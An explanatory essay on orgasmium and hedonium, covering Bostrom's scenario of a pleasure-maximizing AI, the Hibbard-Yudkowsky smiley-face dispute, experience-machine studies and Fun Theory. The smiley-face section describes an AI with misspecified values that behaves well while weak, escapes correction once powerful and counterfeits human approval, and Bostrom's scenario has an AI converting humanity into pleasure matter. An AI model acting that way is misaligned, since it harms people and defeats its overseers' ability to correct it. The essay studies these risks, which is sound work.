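# Orgasmium and the case against filling the universe with pleasure

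## What orgasmium is and how an AI might come to make it

Orgasmium is a hypothetical kind of matter, arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible and do nothing else. Nobody knows how to make it. It comes up mostly in arguments about ethics and artificial intelligence, where people imagine a very powerful machine that makes the universe as happy as possible by converting planets, stars, and people into orgasmium. Some people think this would be the best outcome physically possible, while others think it would be about as bad as extinction.

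The wiki of LessWrong, a forum founded by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines orgasmium as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss. "Homogeneous" means that every piece is the same, because its maker has found the best pattern and copied it. Filling all reachable space with copies of one pattern is called tiling. "Limited consciousness" means that orgasmium can feel, though it need not think, remember or know where it is. Its bliss never fades and isn't a reward for anything. According to the wiki, an AI built to "maximize happiness" might simply tile the universe with orgasmium. People who find that prospect awful use it to argue that happiness can't be all we value.

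A thing has terminal value for someone who wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value for someone who wants it for what it leads to, as most people want money. A means can become an end, and *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives sex as an example. Evolution gave animals a sex drive because sex leads to offspring, yet people still enjoy sex when they use birth control.

Hedonism is the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. Philosophers often state it more narrowly, as Theron Pummer (2017) does, as a claim about what is good *for* an individual. The rival view, pluralism, holds that several things are good in themselves, and Pummer points out that most pluralists count pleasure among them. Hedonistic utilitarianism adds the rule that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, no matter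 whose. Someone who accepts both hedonism and this rule can't easily dismiss orgasmium, because together they imply that the best use for any gram of matter is whatever gets the most pleasure out of it.

"Utility" is the slippery word here, because it sounds like a feeling. In decision theory a utility function is only a scoring rule. It assigns a number U(o) to each possible outcome o, and the agent picks the action a with the highest expected score:

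EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The formula multiplies each outcome's score by its probability given the action, and adds up the results. Pleasure affects the total only if the scoring function, U, takes it into account. A paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal, scores outcomes by the number of paperclips in them, so a galaxy of paperclips can get a very high score even if nothing in it feels anything. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of machines much cleverer than people, imagines a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. That programmer is looking for a U that tracks how much happiness an outcome contains.

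Utilitronium is the general term for matter arranged to maximize whatever a given theory counts as utility. For a hedonistic utilitarian that is orgasmium, but for a utilitarian who values satisfied preferences it would be something else. Early editors of the wiki had trouble with this distinction. One objected to treating the two as the same thing because orgasmium *experiences* maximum utility, while utilitronium need not be sentient. Another contributor to LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov, replied in January 2011 that the right word was "bliss" or "happiness", since utility isn't necessarily something anyone experiences.

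Orgasmium also differs from a wireheaded person in that it contains no person, and there may never have been one. Wireheading means stimulating a mind's pleasure or reward system directly, bypassing the activities that normally set it off. Someone with an electrode in their brain still has a name, a past and a body, and a friend could disconnect them. So does someone in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experiences the user likes.

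The word was in use by January 2009, when Yudkowsky wrote that aliens who don't mind repetition will "just collapse themselves into orgasmium". He didn't define it, so his readers had probably met it already. One of them replied that he saw no reason not to collapse into orgasmium, at least once we had dealt with duties such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Philosophers and effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, now mostly say "hedonium". According to the EA Forum's *Hedonium* entry, Carl Shulman introduced that term in March 2012 in his essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* He also named its opposite, "dolorium", which is hardware optimized for pain, and argued that the two would be equally efficient. Simon Knutsson, a critic of the essay, notes that this leaves out the cost of making the hardware, and that pain hardware might be cheaper or easier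 to make.

### Cutting a mind down to its pleasure

Bostrom gives the most concrete account of how an AI would make orgasmium. He imagines an AI that has hedonism as its final goal and can reach a large part of the universe. The pleasure it can produce is roughly the resources it controls multiplied by the pleasure it gets from each unit of them. Physics limits the resources, so once the AI has acquired all it can, it tries to get more pleasure from each unit, which is the only way left to increase the total.

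The AI starts by turning matter into computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and running euphoric digital minds on it. It then removes whatever the euphoria doesn't need. Memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (planning and self-control) can all go, leaving little besides reward circuitry. The AI can simulate what remains in less detail, without the lower-level workings of neurons. Where the minds repeat a calculation, it can store the answer in a lookup table. It might also let many minds share most of the machinery they run on, which would make it hard to say how many minds there are.

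An AI could produce far more pleasure by simulating only the parts of a mind that generate it. Suppose, for illustration, that the circuits for euphoria take up a hundredth of a simulated mind. An AI that drops the rest can run a hundred euphoric things where it used to run one, and if coarser simulation then cuts the computation each needs by a factor of ten, it can run a thousand. None of these steps requires malice or a mistake, because any competent engineer who was told that only the pleasure counts would take them.

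Yudkowsky's account of a paperclip maximizer also helps explain why orgasmium would be so uniform. He expects the maximizer to put a great deal of effort into searching for better methods at first. As the search brings diminishing returns, he expects it to put more and more effort into making paperclips by the best method it knows. By the same reasoning, an AI maximizing pleasure would find one optimal pattern and make an astronomical number of copies of it. It would act differently if it valued variety for its own sake, but hedonism gives it no reason to value it that way.

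People as they are now have no place in this. A human brain is an inefficient way to make pleasure, and Bostrom draws the conclusion bluntly, in a passage that the mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes: "a likely consequence is that we all die." (Bostrom himself would rather hold back one galaxy for us.)

All of these shortcuts depend on the AI having the right definition of pleasure. If the definition leaves out even a small part of what pleasure requires, the AI will discard that part as waste. Bostrom compares the result to a smiley-face sticker photocopied trillions upon trillions of times and plastered across the galaxies, because the computation would run without anyone feeling anything. Even if the shortcuts preserve the pleasure, he says it is unclear how desirable the outcome would be.

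### The argument with Bill Hibbard

The smiley face comes from an older dispute. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed making superintelligent machines safe by giving them love for all humans as their primary emotion. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced the complex machines' behavior and unhappiness discouraged it. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to do whatever earns it reward.

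In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of how a well-meant design could go fatally wrong. If such a system counted a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, a superintelligence built on it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, which are much easier to produce than contented people.

Hibbard's *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) rejects this scenario as absurd because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being, a difference that even the simple neural networks of the day could learn. Hibbard also complained that Yudkowsky had attributed to him a particular, primitive algorithm, when he had proposed reinforcement learning only as a general framework and had left the algorithm open because nobody yet knew which one would work.

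Yudkowsky (2006) answers that telling things apart is different from sorting them the way somebody wants. A superintelligence could certainly tell a smiley from a face, but examples alone can't determine whether it would put both in the category "smile". Yudkowsky counts the possible concepts in *Magical Categories* (2008), which expands on this answer. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A concept sorts each of those into yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts, and any realistic set of training pictures is compatible with an unimaginable number of them. Which one the machine learns depends on how it generalizes.

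He illustrates this with a story that he admits may be a legend. Army researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, using half of their 200 photographs, and it then classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The tanks had been photographed on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a network the size of a planet would have made the same error on the same pictures. An AI with Hibbard's values would also give no warning, because while it is weak it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it looks well behaved. By the time it can build molecular smileys, nobody can correct it.

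Hibbard's better reply was that people rely all the time on a broad consensus about what words cover, under which a molecular smiley is very clearly not a human. He reasoned that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus too if it was rewarded for agreeing with humans. By then he had also repudiated hard-wiring. In a 2004 paper he had proposed that the AI keep relearning how to recognize people and their happiness, checked by the people it currently recognized. He thought a proof of permanent friendliness was impossible, so he claimed only that this approach was more likely to work.

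I think Yudkowsky would say the crux is whether the part of the machine that assigns reward gets smarter along with the part that makes plans.

If a detector built early in the AI's development continues to determine what counts as a smile, the planner may come to understand exactly what Hibbard meant and still have no reason to act on it. Hibbard's revised design partly addresses this by having the detector keep learning. Yudkowsky objected that human agreement can be counterfeited too. The AI might mass-produce things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

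Molecular smileys feel nothing, so they are not orgasmium. A design like Hibbard's risks producing orgasmium when the AI recognizes happiness correctly and happiness is still its only goal. Robin Lee Powell, another member of the mailing list, raised a version of this problem with Hibbard, saying that the AI will find the pleasure centers in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that the AI should aim at long-term life satisfaction rather than immediate pleasure. He said people recognize that satisfaction in others who are active, have love in their lives and do meaningful work, and the AI would recognize it too. Powell still objected that, for such a machine, latching the pleasure centers or "satisfaction centers" on would count as long-term satisfaction.

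Hibbard had other safeguards. His AI would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it gained nothing by killing miserable people. It would also combine people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, meant to give it no reason to simply create more people. But averaging still rewards adding people who are happier than average. Adding ninety people at happiness 10 to ten people at happiness 5 raises the average from 5 to 9.5. The safeguard works only if the AI refuses to count blobs of orgasmium as people, so it again depends entirely on the AI's ability to recognize people. Yudkowsky dismissed the whole list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. *Happiness maximizer*, a later outline by Yudkowsky, traces the path such conversations take, from smiley faces to pleasure, to happiness, to "true happiness", and finally to "do what I mean", with the word "just" fading at each step.

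Unlike the machines in Hibbard's plan, today's leading models learn the concept of happiness from vast amounts of human writing, and their developers then train them toward good conduct using feedback and written principles. This makes a machine much less likely to misunderstand what people mean by a smile, but it doesn't by itself determine what the machine will aim for.

### How little could still feel pleasure

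In *Hedonium's semantic problem*, Armstrong (2015) argues that an AI aiming at real pleasure would have to stop making Bostrom's economies much earlier than most people assume, because going further would remove the pleasure too.

He begins with a deliberately naive design, a program that holds a variable called "My_happiness" at its maximum and repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" forever. If the words "happiness" and "suffering" swapped meanings in English, the unchanged program's message would mean that it had ultimate suffering. So the label can't make the program happy. Something has to connect the program's symbols to what they stand for, a connection philosophers call grounding.

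Armstrong suggests some ways to check whether a system's symbols are grounded. If they are, the system should be able to make at least passable predictions. Its symbols should be so richly related that only one sensible interpretation fits them all. They should also behave like the real concepts in ways the programmers didn't hand-code.

A stripped-down mind would have trouble passing these checks. If the bliss involves building on the memory of one's happiest experience, the program needs a working memory system. It must store many memories, retrieve them and use them, so that an outside analyst would conclude it was a memory even if the code called it "spatula". A pointer to a memory stored elsewhere isn't enough, because changing what is stored there would change what the program means. That rules out a good part of Bostrom's list, at least for this kind of happiness. If the bliss instead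 involves expecting happiness to increase, the program needs real expectations, which can be surprised and are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A program that runs identically a trillion times has expectations that are always right or always wrong. Armstrong also worries that running identical copies everywhere may amount to running the program once and playing back a recording.

Once he has restored enough to satisfy himself, he has agents that learn, explore and interact, and are also extremely happy. He says he probably wouldn't object to a universe of those, but he doubts that "hedonium" is the right name for it.

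Critics replied that Armstrong had treated two questions as one. A mind may need different things to *mean* something than to *feel* something, and an animal might be as happy as a person. In that case, a minimum level of complexity would limit how densely one could pack the universe with pleasure, but one could still do it. Another critic proposed filling the universe with wireheaded humans, or their disembodied brains, which would surely feel real pleasure. Armstrong answered that if they never use their memories, and a lobotomy would change nothing, they are in effect lobotomized. That is a good reason to doubt that they are still people in any full sense, but it doesn't show that they feel nothing. His examples are also all pleasures that involve a memory or an expectation, so they are less informative about pleasures like the warmth of a bath, which doesn't obviously refer to anything.

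A recent proposal from within effective altruism is nearly the opposite, that researchers should start working out how to build hedonium. It rests on illusionism, the view that experiences are real but lack the special properties many philosophers credit them with, such as being private, indescribable and beyond the reach of science. For an illusionist, the pain of a burnt finger is a state of the brain, and the state doesn't have to generate anything further. On this view, looking for something further is like being a nineteenth-century biologist who understands reproduction and self-regulation but still asks which of them produces the *life*. If illusionism is right, how simple a system can be and still feel pleasure is a difficult empirical question, but an answerable one. Researchers would study what happens in a brain when someone judges that they are enjoying themselves, and build the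 simplest system that does the same.

The proposal's author puts the chance that illusionism is true at about 60 percent and doesn't want to fill the universe with orgasmium. The author claims only that happiness that takes few resources to produce is worth having if little else of value is lost, and that the research would help in judging the welfare of AI systems. The author concedes that neuroscience is a long way from being able to do this. Brain scans also couldn't settle which features of pleasure matter. People laugh when they are pleased and curse when they are hurt, but most of us would say that an animal that does neither can still feel pleasure and pain that matter, so laughing isn't essential. The illusionist has to make the same kind of judgment about every other feature of pleasure, but has given up the usual way of making it, which is asking whether the feeling itself is still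 there.

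## Yudkowsky's case that happiness is not all people value

If someone worked out how to make matter that really feels bliss, whether people would want a universe of it would depend on whether they want anything besides happiness. *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* argues that they do (Yudkowsky, 2007). The essay doesn't use the word "orgasmium", but Yudkowsky writes that he has no wish to become a pleasure center in a vat. In the comments, a reader described a larger version, a universe of computers that do nothing but simulate a person in ultimate happiness, over and over.

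### The pill that simulates discovery

The essay begins with a conversation between Yudkowsky and Greg Stock, a futurist who had argued that pills simulating the joy of scientific discovery would soon replace the real thing. Yudkowsky said such pills were probably possible but that he wouldn't take them. Stock answered that the pills would be so much better that real science couldn't compete. "I agree that's possible, so I'll make sure never to take them," Yudkowsky said. Each man's attitude surprised the other.

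Yudkowsky's target is the view that every human desire comes down to a desire for ourselves and others to be happy, which he had just met in Sam Harris's book *The End of Faith*. This isn't the view that people are selfish, since it allows them to care about a stranger's happiness as much as their own. His argument against it has roughly these steps:

1. If happiness is all that someone ultimately values, then nothing else about an outcome can count in their choices, except as a way of getting happiness.
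2. A pill could give someone the joy of discovery without any discovery, and more joy than real science gives.
3. Yudkowsky would refuse the pill.
4. He would refuse it because he values real discovery for its own sake, and not because taking it would cost anyone happiness.
5. So happiness is not all that he ultimately values.
6. Most people are like him in this respect.
7. So happiness is not all that most people ultimately value.

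Step 5 is enough to refute the claim that *every* human desire reduces to happiness, because a single counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky writes only about "my values". The case against orgasmium also needs step 6, because that case concerns what nearly everyone would lose.

Yudkowsky first argues that hedonists have to meet a demanding standard. People usually do things that make them happy, but that doesn't make happiness their only reason. When Yudkowsky gets a headache while writing a blog post, he may take an ibuprofen both because he dislikes the pain for its own sake and because he wants to get on with the post. To show that all value reduces to happiness, a hedonist has to show that happiness is the only consequence that counts, not just that it figures in most of our decisions or even that it is the most important consequence in all of them. Yudkowsky credits this point to a paper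 by Sober and Wilson, though he couldn't remember which one.

One reader tried to meet the standard by defining "happiness" as the last reason we reach when we keep asking why someone wants something, a role the reader said "God wills it" used to fill. On this definition, caring about real discovery is a way of caring about happiness, so step 1 no longer rules anything out. Another reader replied that if everything is about happiness, the word no longer means much. The definition also defeats the argument for orgasmium. If Yudkowsky's happiness consists of whatever he ultimately wants, and he wants to make real discoveries, then an AI can't make him happy by stimulating a pleasure center.

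### What Yudkowsky values besides the feeling

Yudkowsky doesn't think that art or knowledge has value with nobody around. He imagines a screensaver in a closed room, producing beautiful pictures that no one ever sees, and concedes that he wouldn't value it. Everything he values involves people and their experiences at some point. He holds that *full* value requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it.

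That leaves open how much the enjoyment is worth alone. For illustration, let J be the amount of joy, let D be 1 if the discovery is real and 0 if it isn't, and let the value be

V = aJ + bJD

A discovery that nobody enjoys has J = 0 and is worth nothing, like the screensaver. With a = 1 and b = 9, a real discovery that brings one unit of joy is worth 10, and a pill has to deliver more than ten units of joy to be worth more. With a = 0, no dose of the pill is worth anything. Yudkowsky's refusal of pills that are "so much better" suggests that his own a is small, but he doesn't say in the essay that it is zero. Whether a is small or zero matters for orgasmium, because an AI with a galaxy to work with could make J enormous.

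His other examples support step 4 by ruling out ways the refusal might really be about feelings. He would be disturbed if people retreated into holodecks, the simulation rooms of *Star Trek*, and fell in love with characters who had no inner life. To check that he doesn't just dislike knowing his beloved is fake, he adds a pill that would make him forget he ever went in, and he still wouldn't go. He feels the same way about freedom. If a hidden manipulator arranged people's lives so that they ended up exactly as happy as they would have been through their own efforts, he would judge that humanity had done less well, even if nobody ever found out. The things he values for their own sake include art, science, love, lust, freedom and friendship.

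A hedonist can still explain the refusal in terms of happiness. Real discoveries help other people, so someone who cared only about total happiness might turn down the pill for their sake. That explanation doesn't work if the discovery will never be useful to anyone. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein raised a deeper objection in 2000 while discussing the similar case of the experience machine. He argued that pleasure shapes all our desires, including the desire to stay in touch with reality. That may be true, but the object of a desire can differ from its origin. The sex drive evolved because it led to reproduction, for example, yet people who use birth control want sex without reproducing.

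### The experience machine, and what orgasmium takes away

One reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion as Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need you outside. In a 1989 version, you plug in for life and forget that you did, and the machine can include some randomness to keep its pleasures from becoming predictable.

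Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in because we want to do certain things, not just experience doing them, and because we want to be a certain sort of person. *The Experience Machine*, a University of Notre Dame course page from God and the Good Life, quotes him calling someone floating in a tank "an indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind nor witty, and describing plugging in as "a kind of suicide."

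Stock's pill replaces one pleasure in a life that is otherwise real. Nozick's machine replaces the whole life but leaves a person with what seem to be friends, setbacks and ambitions. Orgasmium also removes the person, the story and the illusion of a life, leaving only the pleasure.

Anyone who refuses the experience machine because it lacks real achievements or real friends has the same reason to reject orgasmium. Anyone who would accept the machine for its adventures may well reject orgasmium, which has none. The objection to deception doesn't carry over, because the person in the tank is badly deceived, while orgasmium believes nothing and so can't be wrong. If people refuse the machine only because it deceives them, we can infer little about orgasmium from their refusal.

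### Do people refuse because they value reality?

A survey can test step 6, that most people are like Yudkowsky. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's 1974 question to 79 first-year students of marketing and philosophy. Sixty-six of them, or 84 percent, preferred reality.

People might say no simply because they prefer whatever they already have. This status quo bias threatens step 4. Felipe De Brigard tested for it in 2010 by reversing the question. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to your door and explains that your brain was plugged into an experience machine by mistake, that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and that you can leave if you like.

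De Brigard gave students different descriptions of their real life, with 24 students for each description. When he gave no details, 54 percent chose reality. When the real life was in a maximum-security prison, 13 percent did, and when it was that of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 percent did. If people cared strongly about reality for its own sake, we would expect most of them to choose it, at least in the Monaco version. De Brigard concluded that people are mostly reluctant to give up the life they know, whether it is real or virtual. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

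The samples are so small that a result of 50 percent among 24 people is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. De Brigard also never asked his students Nozick's original question. His version has the opposite bias, because the machine is now the status quo, and leaving it also means leaving everyone you know.

Weijers designed a fairer test, in which a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and had nearly all his best experiences in the machine. Students had to say which life would be best for Boris from now on, ignoring the effects on anyone else. About 55 percent of the 77 who answered chose the machine.

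Weijers had also tried versions in between, and Weijers (2018), *Experience Machine Experiments*, shows roughly what changed people's answers. Support for the machine began at 16 percent and rose by 16 points when he removed various irrelevant factors from Nozick's story. It rose by another 12 when students chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and by 12 more when the stranger had already spent half his life in the machine. Even if status quo bias accounts for both of the last two increases, it explains 24 of the 40 points, so it is a real effect but not the whole reason people refuse.

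People are also more willing to accept a friendlier-looking device. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29 percent of people would accept an experience machine, but 53 percent would accept an experience pill. Yudkowsky thought pills made the matter clearer, but in this study a majority accepted one. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, however, Lorenzo Buscicchi points out that this pill changes how people feel without hiding the world from them. It therefore tests whether our feelings should fit our circumstances more than whether we want contact with reality. Stock's pill tests some of both, because it supplies a feeling that would normally come with a real discovery.

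These majorities don't show that people care only about pleasure. Boris's life in the machine was far more enjoyable than his real one, and someone can value reality and still give it up for a large enough gain. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life for him.

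Rowland's test has its own weakness, which is that respondents couldn't answer that the two lives are equally good, as a hedonist should. Rowland replies that respondents also had to explain their choice, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. Buscicchi also worries that choosing reality in this version means giving up no pleasure, so anyone with the slightest doubt about hedonism should choose the real life just in case. The result is therefore good evidence that people give reality some weight, but poor evidence of how much.

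Economists have since tested the same question with money. According to the AEA RCT Registry (2023), participants made decisions for a man they knew as Alex, who would receive two economics books with handwritten notes to him from their authors. The notes were either genuine or fake, and Alex preferred genuine ones, though nobody could tell them apart afterwards. Participants chose how much of Alex's surprise bonus to give up to get him the genuine notes, both when he would learn which he had and when he wouldn't. Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* reports that 22 percent of participants treated Alex's welfare as depending only on his beliefs, 42 percent treated it as independent of them, and 29 percent cared about both. So about seven in ten counted something that Alex would never feel. This is probably the best support for step 6, because participants made choices about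 real money instead of imagining life in a tank.

*The Universal pure pleasure machine* (Inglis, 2021) reports the experiment closest to orgasmium. Inglis argues that Nozick's machine is a poor test of hedonism because it offers much besides pleasure, including the chance to pursue truth or beauty. Her machine provides only a constant, heroin-like high, with no virtual world, and every sentient being is plugged into it. In a study that included a Chinese university, she asked people whether this was a good future that we should want to achieve, and only 5.3 percent said yes.

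Buscicchi suspects that when a scenario plugs everyone in, people answer a moral question instead of one about their own good. That is a fair objection to a test of Nozick's argument, but for orgasmium we want the moral question answered. His other worry is harder to dismiss. People may picture the machine as boring, or be disgusted by the thought of heroin, and then they are rejecting something less pleasant than what Inglis described.

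### Wanting without liking

Brain research supports Yudkowsky's case without relying on imaginary machines. There is evidence that the brain produces desire and pleasure by different processes, which makes it harder to believe that everything we want is really pleasure. Luke Muehlhauser, who later ran Yudkowsky's research institute, used this evidence in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a 2011 sequel to Yudkowsky's essay. He returned to the subject with Louie Helm in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012).

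In the account they report, pleasure is a "gloss" that small brain regions called hedonic hotspots add to otherwise neutral sensations, not a sensation itself. Desire depends on a separate system that uses the chemical dopamine. An AI that maximized pleasure could therefore add the gloss to the experience of lying motionless on the ground, while one that maximized satisfied desires could rewire us to want only to lie there. The results might look the same from outside, but only the first guarantees pleasure.

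Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge separate "wanting" from "liking", partly because of experiments on how animals react to tastes. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, they recall once believing, like other neuroscientists, that dopamine was the pleasure chemical. Repeated drug use makes the dopamine system more sensitive, so on that theory addicts should enjoy their drugs more and be able to get by on less, but this isn't what happens in addiction.

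The split appears in people too. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) reports that drugs that block dopamine, and diets that reduce it, made people want less of a food or drug without making them rate it as less pleasant. Edmund Rolls regards such cases as exceptions, often caused by artificial interference. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) explains why wanting and liking should usually go together. An animal has to work for a reward and also feel good on receiving it, and it is efficient for genes to specify the reward once for both purposes. But even if the split is unusual, it shows that wanting something doesn't have to involve expecting to enjoy it.

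That helps Yudkowsky against anyone who says people can only pursue pleasure, but it helps him less with the pill. The "wanting" that dopamine drives is an urge set off by cues, such as the sight of a cigarette. *The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* distinguishes it from ordinary wanting, which has a goal in mind. Yudkowsky's refusal is the ordinary kind, and the research doesn't show what motivates it.

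Muehlhauser and Helm also describe an experiment that should make us cautious about step 4. Researchers showed men two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, and then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most didn't notice, and explained why they preferred the face they were now holding. One praised the woman's smile, though the woman he had picked looked solemn. People who say they refuse the pill because they value real discovery may be just as wrong about their reasons.

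Hedonists can also use the research. An addict who craves a drug that no longer gives pleasure doesn't seem to benefit from getting it, apart from relief. If we can want things that do us no good, wanting something doesn't prove that it is good for us.

### From what people value to what is good

The most serious objection came in 2007 from a reader of the essay who signed as Toby. He agreed with Yudkowsky that people don't aim only at happiness, but he thought happiness was the only thing that makes a life go well for the person living it. On his view, you could fight to avoid the pill, and your life would still go better if somebody slipped it into your drink. Yudkowsky had asked whether we *should* care about anything besides happiness, and Toby complained that Yudkowsky had only said what he *would* do.

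Another reader asked what use a morality is if it doesn't motivate you. Toby could answer that people often fail to want what is good for them. Most of us also value money, as Buscicchi notes, but that doesn't mean anyone who doesn't is making a mistake.

The usual way to close the gap is an argument from the best explanation, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out in *Freebie Problem*. Most reasonable people prefer reality even when the machine offers them much better experiences. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake, and the best explanation of that is that reality really is good in itself. The experiments cast doubt on the first inference, since bias explains part of the preference. Toby objects to the second. A hedonist can say that people came to care about reality because those who lost touch with it tended to starve, which explains the attitude without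 making it correct.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Peter Railton, who links what people value to what is good for them in a different way. He held that nothing can be good for a person unless they would find it at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. This counts against theories on which knowledge improves your life even if it wouldn't attract you at all. But it doesn't count against pleasure, which nearly everyone finds attractive, or imply that everything attractive is good.

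Yudkowsky's argument could show either that people value things besides happiness or that happiness is not the only thing that is good. The evidence for the first claim is strong, even after we allow for status quo bias and for how badly people explain their own choices. The essay offers little support for the second beyond Yudkowsky's confidence in his own values. Someone who thinks that what is good depends on what people would value after careful reflection can get from the first claim to the second fairly easily, but a hedonist who thinks people can be wrong about what is good will accept only the first.

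If the first conclusion is true, an AI built to carry out people's wishes would have no reason to make orgasmium, even if hedonism is also true. An AI built to do whatever is best might still make it.

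## What a universe of identical bliss would leave out

Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that people value more than happiness still has to say what else they value and how much it matters. His early list of questions on this, *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), includes whether "blissing out" your pleasure center is the highest form of existence. He answered at length in the *Fun Theory* posts of December 2008 to January 2009, which describe the kind of life people might still want once machines can do everything for them.

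Yudkowsky condensed the posts into *31 Laws of Fun* (2009). The features most relevant to orgasmium are challenge, novelty that teaches something, involvement with other minds, and directing one's own life.

*High Challenge* (Yudkowsky, 2008) begins with the old prophecy that machines will do all the work while people play computer games. But good games take effort, so somebody will write programs to get players past the hard parts, until everyone is staring forever at a screen that says "YOU WIN". Yudkowsky would rather clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges. Orgasmium is like that screen because it gives the reward without the game. One reader of the post said that people turned into orgasmium, even briefly, would never want it to stop. Another replied that most people wouldn't object to having a slab of jelly for a brain either, once they had one. The comparison isn't quite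 fair, because jelly feels nothing and orgasmium feels wonderful, but not wanting to change back doesn't prove the change was good.

Yudkowsky thinks other people matter partly because their minds are among the most complicated things we deal with, and because we sympathize with them instead of treating them as machines to be operated. He therefore advises against giving everyone an artificially perfect romantic partner. He also doesn't want powerful beings to arrange our lives for us, even kindly. He suggests a world with stable rules that are the same for everyone, where people still have to plan their own futures.

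Orgasmium has nothing to learn, nobody to meet and no future to plan. A hedonist could agree that people as they are now should seek these things, since challenges and friends make us happy. But an AI that could produce the happiness directly wouldn't need them. Yudkowsky's list counts against orgasmium only if people want some of the things on it for their own sake, which he argues most fully for novelty.

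### Which repetition is boring

In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would remove most of the future's expected value. He cares less about the unpleasant feeling of boredom than about the preference behind it for not doing the same thing over and over. Orgasmium would never feel bored, so the objection to its repetition comes from us as outside observers.

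Plenty of repetition is harmless. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, and a mind running on a computer wouldn't want to get bored with switching transistors. Yudkowsky excuses these processes because they are too simple for us to avoid repeating, and because more interesting activities depend on them. He also excuses very general habits, such as changing your beliefs when you see new evidence. A scientist who got bored with that and started believing anything posted on the internet forum 4chan would be making a mistake, because the same habit leads to endlessly different discoveries.

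Yudkowsky wants novelty somewhere between surface details and a mind's basic workings. Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever is boring even if the pixels are a slightly different color each time, because the player learns nothing new. He also imagines a conscious chess program that enjoys every game until it gains access to its own code and sees itself running the same position evaluator and sorting routine again and again. He admits to a small fear that understanding intelligence would bore him in the same way, but he thinks a mind could reasonably exempt its own basic workings from boredom.

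Yudkowsky excuses the repetition in cell division partly because cell division supports something else. Orgasmium's bliss supports nothing else, which weakens the defense that its repetition is just as harmless. Some readers proposed a simpler rule, that we don't get bored with things we do only as a means to something else. That rule doesn't cover orgasmium either, because bliss is its only purpose.

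### Would any clever agent get bored?

Evolution probably gave us boredom because animals that explored found more food and mates. One objection is that any capable agent, including an AI, would also get bored, because it has to explore to find better ways of reaching its goals.

Yudkowsky answers that exploring doesn't require a love of novelty. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips a day, and that spending 20 days searching, without making any, has a 50 percent chance of finding a method that makes 12. After the search, it would make an average of 11 a day. With 1,000 days left, searching gets it 10,780 paperclips on average, compared with 10,000 if it doesn't search, so it searches. With 100 days left, searching gets it only 880 on average, compared with 1,000, so it keeps its current method. It explores as much as is worthwhile and never gets tired of making paperclips.

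People, by contrast, want a steady trickle of novelty throughout their lives, which isn't the most efficient way to explore. Yudkowsky concludes that novelty has become a terminal value for us, much as sex has.

Competition is a good reason to expect rival AIs to keep exploring, because minds that stop learning would lose to minds that don't. But this doesn't save the objection, because the AIs could treat exploring as a chore. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who have found the best video game level they know of and do nothing but replay it, while unconscious AIs search for a better one. Their game still has scenery and a player, but aliens who don't mind life becoming simple have no reason to keep either if they can get the excitement without them, so they might end up as orgasmium.

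### Yudkowsky's taste, or everyone's?

The economist Robin Hanson asked whether this was the human concept of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. He said plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and when they do want something new, such as a car, they often want it for status rather than because they expect to learn from it. Another reader pointed out that some people happily play the racing game Mario Kart thousands of times, while others always need the latest Final Fantasy.

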